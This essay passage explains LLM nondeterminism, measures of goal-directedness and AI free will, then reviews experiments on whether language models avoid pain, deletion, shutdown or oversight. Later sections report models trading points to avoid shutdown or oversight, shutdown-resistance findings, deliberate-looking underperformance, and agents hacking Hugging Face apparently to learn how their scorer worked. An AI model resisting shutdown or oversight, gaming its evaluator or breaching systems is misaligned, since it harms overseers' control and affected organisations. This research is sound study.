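A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, and running the model does not change them. The program combines the weights with the text so far, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Like Life's rule, the calculation of the probabilities is a fixed function, so any deliberate randomness enters during sampling.

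The program usually picks each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, so the same question can get different answers. But an operator can set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program take the likeliest token every time. The same question should then get the same answer.

In practice, a large language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test that gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to say that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other eight that he was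 born in New York City. Small differences like this can grow because the model calculates each token from the text before it.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals.

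Thinking Machines Lab found that the answers vary because the server processes a different number of customers' requests together as traffic rises and falls. This number, called the batch size, affects the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips that run these models, because the chips do many calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. Once the lab had rewritten the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical.

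The change makes the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the best version of the lab's replacement. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since built on the lab's method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Engineers also have to control factors other than batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how outputs diverge across different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision.

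The server in the Feynman test was deterministic all along, in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would have produced exactly the same set of answers. A user who sees only her own question is like someone watching one corner of a Life grid. A glider may come in from outside her view and change what happens there, although the rule has not changed. So anyone who calls an AI system deterministic has to say what they are holding fixed:

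| What stays the same | What follows |
|---|---|
| The text, the weights and the order of every addition | The same probabilities for the next token |
| All of these, with temperature 0 or the same series of pseudo-random numbers | The same whole answer |
| Only the user's question | Answers that may differ, even at temperature 0 |

An agent that reads web pages or email takes input from the outside world, but we can still call it deterministic if the same inputs would always lead it to do the same things. This can be true even in an indeterministic universe, and it is the only kind of determinism the comparison with Life needs.

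### Would randomness make any difference to its goals?

Suppose an agent that books train tickets runs for a week at temperature 0 on a server with the lab's fix, so its output is deterministic. The next week, the operator turns on random sampling. The weights and instructions stay the same, and the agent books much the same trains with slightly different wording. It is hard to see how random sampling could have given the agent goals it lacked in the first week, and sampling did not obviously remove any goals it already had.

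Enough randomness would take away a program's goals. At a very high sampling temperature, a language-model agent asked to make a booking would produce nonsense instead. A little randomness can help, for instance when an agent would otherwise repeat the same failed step forever. But pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic program can generate, would get it out of the loop just as well, as they did for Taylor and Dennett's chess programs.

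An incompatibilist may answer that agency needs an open future, which a program at temperature 0 lacks. Random sampling would hardly satisfy her, though. In the Feynman test, other customers' traffic determined whether the answer said "Queens" or "New York City". If a Geiger counter had determined it instead, the future might have been open, but the model would have had no more control over the result. She can still say that openness is necessary but not sufficient. Her objection would then apply to both weeks of the ticket agent's work, unless the agent's random numbers came from a truly random source, and to people too if our universe is deterministic. She could also borrow Fodor's distinction between acting on desires and being free, and say that a program may have goals but no free will.

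### What would it do if the world worked differently?

Researchers who try to define what it means for an AI system to have goals mostly leave determinism aside and ask how the system's behaviour depends on its situation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built an influential definition on Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". They proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

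Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The same sum for other settings gives this table:

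| Chance of ending up where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Gets the cheese by aiming right | Gets the cheese by aiming left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that goes right because it is likely to find cheese there will switch to the left when the experimenters move the cheese. It will also switch if they make the ice so slippery that aiming left usually takes it to the right. A mouse that merely has a habit of going right won't switch in either case. The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change, for example through repeated trials.

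By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before and makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error. During training, the policy adapts to whatever its actions lead to. Once the developers freeze the policy, in general only the training process still counts as an agent.

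In Life, the fishhook eater is like the thermostat. If gliders started coming down a different lane, the eater would stay where it was, but the hacker would move it. The verdict on the frozen policy does not necessarily exclude language models. Their weights are frozen too, but they can adapt to changes that show up in the text they are working on. If someone tells the ticket agent that a railway has swapped the buttons for "buy" and "cancel", and it then presses the other button, its behaviour has adapted although its weights have not changed. Nothing in the definition rules that out for a program that runs at temperature 0.

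The test is related to the broad method but stricter. It compares worlds in which the system's actions have different consequences, and each of those worlds can be deterministic. The block with a stray cell nearby had alternatives under the broad method, but it correctly fails this test because it has no policy that would adapt to anything.

### A score for goal-directedness

By Kenton's definition, a system either is an agent or isn't one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which they consider closer to Dennett's view. They also found that Kenton's method could classify the same mouse differently depending on which quantities the researcher labelled as "mechanisms" in the diagram. Their measure applies the intentional stance directly. A system is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that the hypothesis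 "it is trying to achieve this" predicts its behaviour better than chance.

The researcher states the objective as a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a number. The score of a policy π is then

```
MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of  E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D) − ln (1/n) ) ]
```

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". *D* is a decision, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each π′ is a policy that a system pursuing *U* with some level of skill might have, and π′(*D*) is the probability that this policy gives to the option the system took. For each average value of *U* that a system could achieve, the candidate π′ is the most random policy that achieves it, because this assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The formula measures how well the best π′ predicts the system's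 decisions, minus how well giving every option an equal chance would predict them.

Another mouse shows how the formula works. This one can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, which are equally likely, and it goes one way or the other. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts that it will go towards it with a probability of

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

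where β stands for how reliably it acts on its goal. At β = 0 the prediction is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certainty. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is 0.8, at β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing evenly gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

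| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best prediction | Even guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

One mistake in five therefore lowers the mouse's score by nearly three quarters. A mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because avoiding the cheese so reliably is also unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can give such a mouse a negative score.

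For choices between two equally likely targets, the score is the same kind of saving that made Dennett's noisy bar codes real patterns. Recording each choice of the 80 per cent mouse takes about 0.72 bits on average instead of 1, a saving of 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the table's units.

The logarithm of a probability in the formula is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the probability is 1. A system therefore gets the highest possible score only if the hypothesis predicts every one of its choices with certainty, which is impossible if those choices contain any randomness. Determinism in a system's choices is thus required for the top score and does not rule out goal-directedness.

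Determinism isn't enough by itself, however, because the mouse's choice must vary with the location of the cheese. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, is completely deterministic. It finds the cheese half the time, so the hypothesis that it wants the cheese predicts its turns no better than a coin toss, and it scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated four-by-ten grid in which an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The more decisions there are, the higher the score can be. They made a good policy act at random some of the time. When it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the objective built into the game. It scored 0.2 at 50 per cent and less than 0.01 at 70 per cent or more.

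The measure works only if the researcher chooses a sensible objective. Every deterministic system scores as perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, as a rock does towards lying still. MacDermott and colleagues therefore saw little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. The objective has to concern something the text affects, such as whether the passenger gets a ticket.

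The score also depends on the situations in which the researcher observed the system. If the cheese always lies beside a lamp, a mouse that goes to the cheese scores as high for seeking lamps as for seeking cheese, and the researcher has to move the lamp to tell the two goals apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggested adding such interventions, which would bring their measure closer to Kenton's.

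Later tests have gone further in that direction, partly because good behaviour is weak evidence of a good goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a capable system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully because this serves its objective, so the evaluation also examines what the model represents internally. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how far a system acts with intention, using a definition they drew from American case law and philosophy. The test includes checking whether the system keeps to its goal when the instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to divert it, and across turns of a conversation. A system that merely reacts gets the lowest grade.

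### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think that no such measure can be objective. Their first example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just as a cheese-seeker might. MacDermott's measure gives every policy 0 here, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score available. This is a problem only if a single number has to settle whether the mouse has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the amount of *evidence* for a goal, and a maze without cheese provides none.

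Rajcic and Søgaard raise a better objection, which concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Researchers can rule out some of these goals by changing the experiment, but there will always be finer distinctions they haven't tested. Dennett's story of Brown and Jones, who both predicted Ella well for years, illustrates the same problem with people.

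They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits someone's model of it. This is right, but it undermines the score less than their paper's title suggests. A researcher has to choose the goal to test, the options and the situations, but once these are fixed, the 80 per cent mouse scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation.

Their practical worries are harder to answer. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI agents constantly deal with people and other agents, so a mouse alone in a maze is a poor model for them.

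Looking inside the system may not help either. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and a mouse may find cheese by searching only for something yellow, in which case nothing in its head represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. However, the networks were very simple, and the experiment used only their raw weights. Researchers who look for goals in a language model can also study what happens inside it as it works on a task, so the result may not apply to language models.

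### List and Martela on free will in machines

The philosopher Christian List, who argued that an action can be possible for an agent even if physics excludes it, applies his view to machines in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. He claims that nothing prevents an AI system from meeting all three conditions, but does not claim that any current system does.

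Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that we can predict well and extensively from the intentional stance. List also uses the stance to decide whether a system is an agent, but he treats our need for it in explaining the system as evidence that the system has beliefs and goals, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. This would answer part of Fodor's complaint, because agency would then be a fact about the system that explains why the stance works.

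List's argument for alternative possibilities starts from how we explain choices. To explain why someone voted for a party, we assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of her aims, and chose on that basis. If the best explanation of an AI system has the same form, he thinks we must accept that the system has options too. Its logic gates may be deterministic, but he looks for options at the level of beliefs and goals, as in the case of the woman and the ball.

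An incompatibilist can object to Drescher's example of the agent beside the cliff. We explain why the agent goes right by saying that it compared going right with going left. This explanation requires the agent to *consider* going left, but not that it could have gone left. List would give the same answer he gave about people, and the case of machines gives his opponents no new reason to accept it.

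The Feynman test shows why List needs his third condition. If we describe the model only as "asked about Feynman", the description leaves out the traffic on the server, so two continuations are possible, but nobody would call that a choice. For List, a goal or belief controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. No goal of the model's controlled its writing "New York City" in this sense, since a different batch size would have changed the words and left any goals as they were. The ticket agent's goal could have controlled its purchase. If the instruction had been to find a hotel, the agent would have bought no ticket, and with the same instruction it would still have bought one on a busier day.

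To avoid giving free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, List adds that we should attribute it to a system only if treating the system as an agent explains clearly more than not doing so. He argues that we can explain the chess computer as a device that goes from each position on the board to a fixed next one. But the shortest way to specify the next position is as the one that scores best by the program's objective, and List admits in a footnote that this may reintroduce choice. Dennett's chess-playing pattern in Life makes the problem worse, because treating it as a player is the only practical way to predict its next move. It seems to be an agent by List's main test but a mere device by his remark about chess computers. The problem comes from relying on which explanations are feasible in practice, since that depends partly on the resources of whoever is explaining.

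The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further than List and says that some existing systems have free will. The abstract of his *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. They set their own goals, plan how to reach them and adjust the plans as results come in. Martela examined two such agents, one of them in the video game Minecraft, and concluded that both meet the three conditions. He calls this functional free will. The Debrief quotes him saying that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict the latest agents, and he told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that nobody can observe free will from the inside.

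List agrees with much of this but dislikes the label, because "functional" may suggest an inferior substitute for some physical kind of free will. He thinks there is no physical kind and that free will exists only at the level of agents.

Martela's claim about prediction seems stronger than his example supports. Knowing that an agent in Minecraft is trying to get iron and has worked out where iron is helps an observer predict what it will do next. It is much less clear what the observer gains by adding that the agent is *free* to look for something else. The success of such predictions therefore supports saying that the agent has a goal, but only someone who already accepts List's argument about options will think it also supports free will.

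Others think that List has left out consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates "functional autonomy", which a machine could have, from free will. It cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. List replies that free will concerns what a system can do, which others can study from outside, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. The research shows how people use the term "free will", so it counts against List to the extent that he means to describe ordinary usage, as he partly does. It has less bearing on goals, since people readily talk about a company's goals without supposing that the company feels anything.

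### Having a goal or imitating someone who has one

A language model learns by predicting text, much of which people wrote while pursuing goals of their own. So when a model writes as though it wanted something, it may only be producing what a person with that desire would be likely to write. *AI and World Models* (2026), a sceptical paper, claims that language models have no beliefs at all, and that they seem to have minds because people instinctively tend to infer mental states in anything that can hold a conversation. This instinct is a good reason to distrust a first impression, but it does not show that the impression is wrong about machines, since the same instinct is usually right when we talk to each other.

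*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a more careful case for doubt. We can work out what a dog believes from what it does because we are confident about what it wants. If it creeps towards the table when nobody is looking, it presumably thinks there is food there. We are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In a plain conversation, a model also does hardly anything besides talk, so we have little to compare with its words, as we would with a person.

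List reports a similar objection, that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users and so have no stable beliefs. He answers with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2025). Training rewards a model only for good predictions, but having an accurate map of the world may be a very good way to predict what people write about it, just as accurate beliefs about geography help people get from Prague to Toronto. Researchers then have to find out whether a particular model has developed such a map. So learning by prediction does not rule out beliefs. The argument is less informative about desires, because an accurate map helps in predicting text on any subject, and a lasting preference for one outcome does not.

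The difference between having a goal and imitating someone who has one also depends on what the system can do. An actor who plays a thief doesn't steal the jewels, but a program that imitates a person buying a train ticket will buy one if it has access to a real booking site and bank account. If the first train is full, it tries the next one, because the person would. At that point, imitating the person differs little from having the goal, at least while the imitation lasts.

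It is more useful to ask how long a program's goal lasts. An AI agent with the same weights will book a ticket for one user and cancel one for another, so if there is a goal, it seems to belong to the whole system running under a particular instruction. List similarly attributes free will to the agent that a computer implements, not to the computer. He compares an agent that does nothing between instructions to a hibernating animal. The comparison is generous, since an animal wakes up wanting much the same things as before, while the ticket agent's next instruction may be to proofread a document.

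A goal that lasts only as long as the user's instruction looks derived, like the vending machine's purpose, which came from its owners. But the sleeper's robot also started with somebody else's goal, and Dennett thought that goal was still real. Kenton and colleagues make the related point that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The clearest candidate for a goal of the system's own would be one that persisted when the instructions changed and still affected what the system did when its users wanted something else.

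## What would show that a language model is avoiding something?

One way to look for such a goal is to give a model a reason to depart from its instructions and see whether it does. Several experiments have done this with things a model might avoid, such as pain or deletion. We can ask the same questions about these models as we did about the eater, including whether the system detects a threat, whether its response prevents the harm, and what counts as harm to it.

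### Giving up points to escape pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from animal research. Some animals tolerate more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. Biologists count such trade-offs as some evidence, though not proof, that an animal feels pleasure and pain.

Keeling and colleagues gave nine language models a similar choice in a text game. The model had to answer 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Its goal was to score as many as possible. The prompt added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst imaginable. They ran the game 50 times at each rating. In a control version that did not mention pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

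They then estimated how each extra point of pain changed a model's odds of choosing 3. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each point multiplied the odds by 0.06, so odds of 10 to 1 at one rating would fall to 0.6 to 1 at the next.

| Model | Odds of choosing 3, multiplied per point of pain | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | Switched from mostly 3 to mostly avoiding it |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | Switched from mostly 3 to mostly avoiding it |
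| Command R+ | 0.23 | Switched from mostly 3 to mostly avoiding it |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | Avoided 3 most of the time at every rating |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | 0.42 | Chose 3 less often as the pain rose, with no clear switch |
| LLaMA 3.1-8b | 0.90 | Hardly changed |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | No relationship | Avoided 3 at every rating |

Even the three models in the last row responded to the threat, since they had always chosen 3 without it. But choosing 2 prevented nothing, because nobody could have hurt a model that chose 3. A man who jumps aside from a film of an oncoming train hasn't avoided a train, though his jump suggests that he would try to avoid a real one. At most, the game could show a similar disposition in a model, and only if the model took the sentence about pain as a prediction of what would happen to it.

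Keeling and colleagues offered other explanations. Developers train models to be harmless, so a model may steer away from any option that sounds dangerous. This fits how Claude 3 Opus behaved in a second version of the game, which described the pain in words. It refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, and said in one refusal that it would not encourage self-harm. With "excruciating" pain, which should be worse, it refused in less than a tenth of runs. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave up a point to escape pain but almost never gave one up when the prompt offered pleasure for choosing 2.

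A model may also be imitating people, who often accept a small loss to escape severe pain. To do this, it would need a fairly detailed representation of how pain affects people's choices, but pain need not motivate the model itself. Keeling and colleagues thought their results could not settle the matter. They concluded that the models were not yet serious candidates for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but that it would be reckless to dismiss the possibility completely.

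A researcher could test for imitation by asking the model what a typical person would choose in the same game. If the model is only imitating people, it should switch at about the rating it predicts for them. A match would be weak evidence of imitation, because people also tend to expect others to choose as they do, but a clear mismatch would count against simple imitation.

A language model's avoidance can still be real if it came from training. Natural selection gave people their aversion to pain, and we still say that they avoid it. It matters whether training produced a response to a harm or only to the word "pain", and researchers can test this by threatening a harm without using the word.

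### Threatening a program with deletion

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with things that could happen to a program. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 would lead to less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a shutdown or a chance of deletion, depending on the version. In a sixth, choosing 2 would earn free time. Each version used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that nothing would happen, so a model that reacted only to the vocabulary would also react at 0. They ran each of eight models 550 times on each version.

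In 23 combinations, the rating had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices. Under a stricter classification, which also required a large effect and an orderly change, five combinations showed a coherent trade-off, 17 a weak one and 26 none. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the control in the deletion game, where it chose 3 at a rating of 0 and gave it up at 1 or above. Almost nothing else changed its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point only when the stated chance of deletion reached 50 per cent.

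Only one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro facing restricted capabilities, changed smoothly enough to reach the top class. But the published prompt for that game describes its scale in terms of "shutdown time", apparently by mistake, so the model may have been responding to the prospect of a shutdown.

A program might also avoid deletion only because a deleted program can't earn more points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. A model protecting its future score should then have stopped avoiding the threats. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 less often. GPT-4o became more sensitive to oversight, with its switching point falling from 7.34 to 3.82, although oversight would not have reduced its score.

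Only GPT-5 seemed to fit the explanation, and its result gives little support. Its response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the final-round test used 10 runs at each rating instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, the uncertainty of an estimate grows by a factor of about √5, so the original *p*-value of 0.00002 would have risen to about 0.06 even if GPT-5 had behaved exactly as before. The estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16.

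The final round removes only one reason for a program to protect itself, because the program might still have other tasks to finish after the game. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to carry out their threats and promises, so here too the models' choices prevented nothing.

### When the model's choice has an effect

In another experiment, the model's response did change what happened next. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool that ended the conversation, as the philosopher Iwan Williams describes in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The researchers had already estimated how each model ranked different kinds of conversation by showing it pairs of transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in them, and asking which had made it "more happy / less sad". Models tended to use the tool more in the kinds of conversation they ranked low, though the link was much stronger for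 some models than for others.

Williams points out that a model may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could explain why it both ranks a conversation low and uses the tool to end it. To test this, researchers could compare a dull but proper conversation with a lively one on a forbidden topic. Williams suggests keeping the conversation the same and changing the internal state that tracks the model's rankings, to see whether the model then ends the conversation. He notes that Ren and colleagues did not give the models a way to prolong conversations they ranked highly.

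Williams reviews related work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked how much it preferred each task. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down, though pushing had no effect in a larger model. Removing the direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, so they did not depend on it the way the loaf's survival depended on the eater. The direction may be only one part of a larger mechanism. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) applies this kind of intervention to the game with points and pain, to find where one model represents the pain and whether altering that representation changes its answer.

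An experiment by Han and colleagues, which Williams also discusses, resembles the Life world more closely. They trained a small language model to move through a maze of squares marked with emojis. Before each move, the model received a message listing what was on the neighbouring squares. During training, one emoji reduced the model's reward and another increased it. The model could therefore detect a bad square before stepping on it and go elsewhere. But a square was bad only because the trainers penalised it, much as a coin is a slug only because of what a vending machine's owners want.

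Han and colleagues found a direction in the model's activity that separated bad endings from good ones, and wrong answers from right ones in mathematics. Pushing the model towards the bad end made it doubt its answers, recheck its reasoning and refuse more requests. They interpreted the direction as an estimate of how well the model was doing relative to its goals. Williams replies that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure. Williams is asking about feelings, but Dennett's argument requires only that a creature detect a harm and prevent it. A better test of avoidance in Dennett's sense would be to swap the two emojis' effects, tell the model the result of each move and see whether it changes its route.

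The harm must also be the avoider's own, or at least something the avoider has a stake in. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear. According to Williams, the model uses the same patterns for its own side of a conversation, the user's side and characters in a story. So activity in the fear pattern does not by itself show that the model is treating anything as a danger to itself.

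### Which tasks would a model rather not do?

Anthropic also tests its models' preferences between tasks when it assesses their welfare. *Task Preferences*, from a set of notes on the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs. In all the models tested, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest link with difficulty, and it was the first model to significantly prefer tasks that involved more independent work. *Model Welfare*, from the same notes, adds that its stated preferences correlated with readings from emotion probes, which measure internal activity like the patterns Sofroniew and colleagues studied. *Opus 4.8 Part 2* reports that the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 also has sections on task preferences and trade-offs.

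A model can prefer one task without being averse to the other. If it has to choose, it will rank two tasks even if it would accept both, refuse both or is nearly indifferent. There is also an obvious explanation for why models prefer helpful and harmless tasks, which is that developers reward them for being helpful and harmless. A fairer test would use pairs of tasks that judges rate equally helpful and harmless. Researchers could also make a task harder to avoid, for example by making the alternative longer, and then assign the model whichever task it chose. If the model accepted more work to avoid one task but not another of the same length, that would be better evidence of aversion.

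Asking a model about itself is a poor test, because its answers depend on what it has just read. According to *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of that model, Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41 per cent. After it received other material, including a draft of Anthropic's report, its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent.

### Avoiding effort or failing at the task?

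A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use all of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. MacDermott's measure gives a clumsy system a lower score than a skilled one with the same goal, but Everitt and colleagues compare each system with its own best possible performance:

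```
goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)
```

In one of the tasks, the model had to choose two blocks out of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked. Each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height, so for a 9-centimetre block, one measurement would be off by about 0.9 centimetres and the average of nine by about 0.3.

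To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to measure a block, then used its errors to simulate 10,000 towers. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, that a model measuring as carefully as it can would average 17, and that its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

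The experiment covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each version of each task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness in the tasks that involved measuring.

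The models may have been avoiding effort, or they may have been serving another goal as well. Everitt and colleagues found that losing track in long conversations did not explain the drop, and the logs showed that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together. But training may have taught them to be brief and to finish promptly. Everitt's score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that was also trying to be brief would look half-hearted about its blocks.

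Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of what it could do. The prompt therefore affects effort, but these results don't show what the model was trying to save. Researchers could tell a model that there is no penalty for extra measurements and that a long answer is welcome. If it then measured properly, a habit of brevity would be the likely explanation. They could also deduct points for each measurement, to see whether the model weighs the lost points against a better estimate. Counting measurements is not enough, since some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action.

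Ambiguous instructions can also make a model look as if it is avoiding something. In the 2025 dispute over whether models that resisted being shut down were trying to preserve themselves, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance it studied disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown came first. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for the evaluation organization METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they inferred from what the agents did and wrote that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program scoring them worked.

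An experimenter can rerun a language model as well as study its records. If the temperature is 0 and the server gives repeatable answers, she can replay a conversation exactly, then run it again with only the sentence that warns of a harm replaced by a neutral one. This is like rerunning a Life grid without the glider. Any change of wording may alter an answer, so she would need to try many warnings and many neutral sentences.

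If the model responds only to the warnings, a researcher can then make its response useless, so that the harm happens whatever the model does, and give the model a chance to find this out. A model that acts to prevent the harm should stop responding or try something else, while one that has merely learned to react to warnings would keep responding as before.
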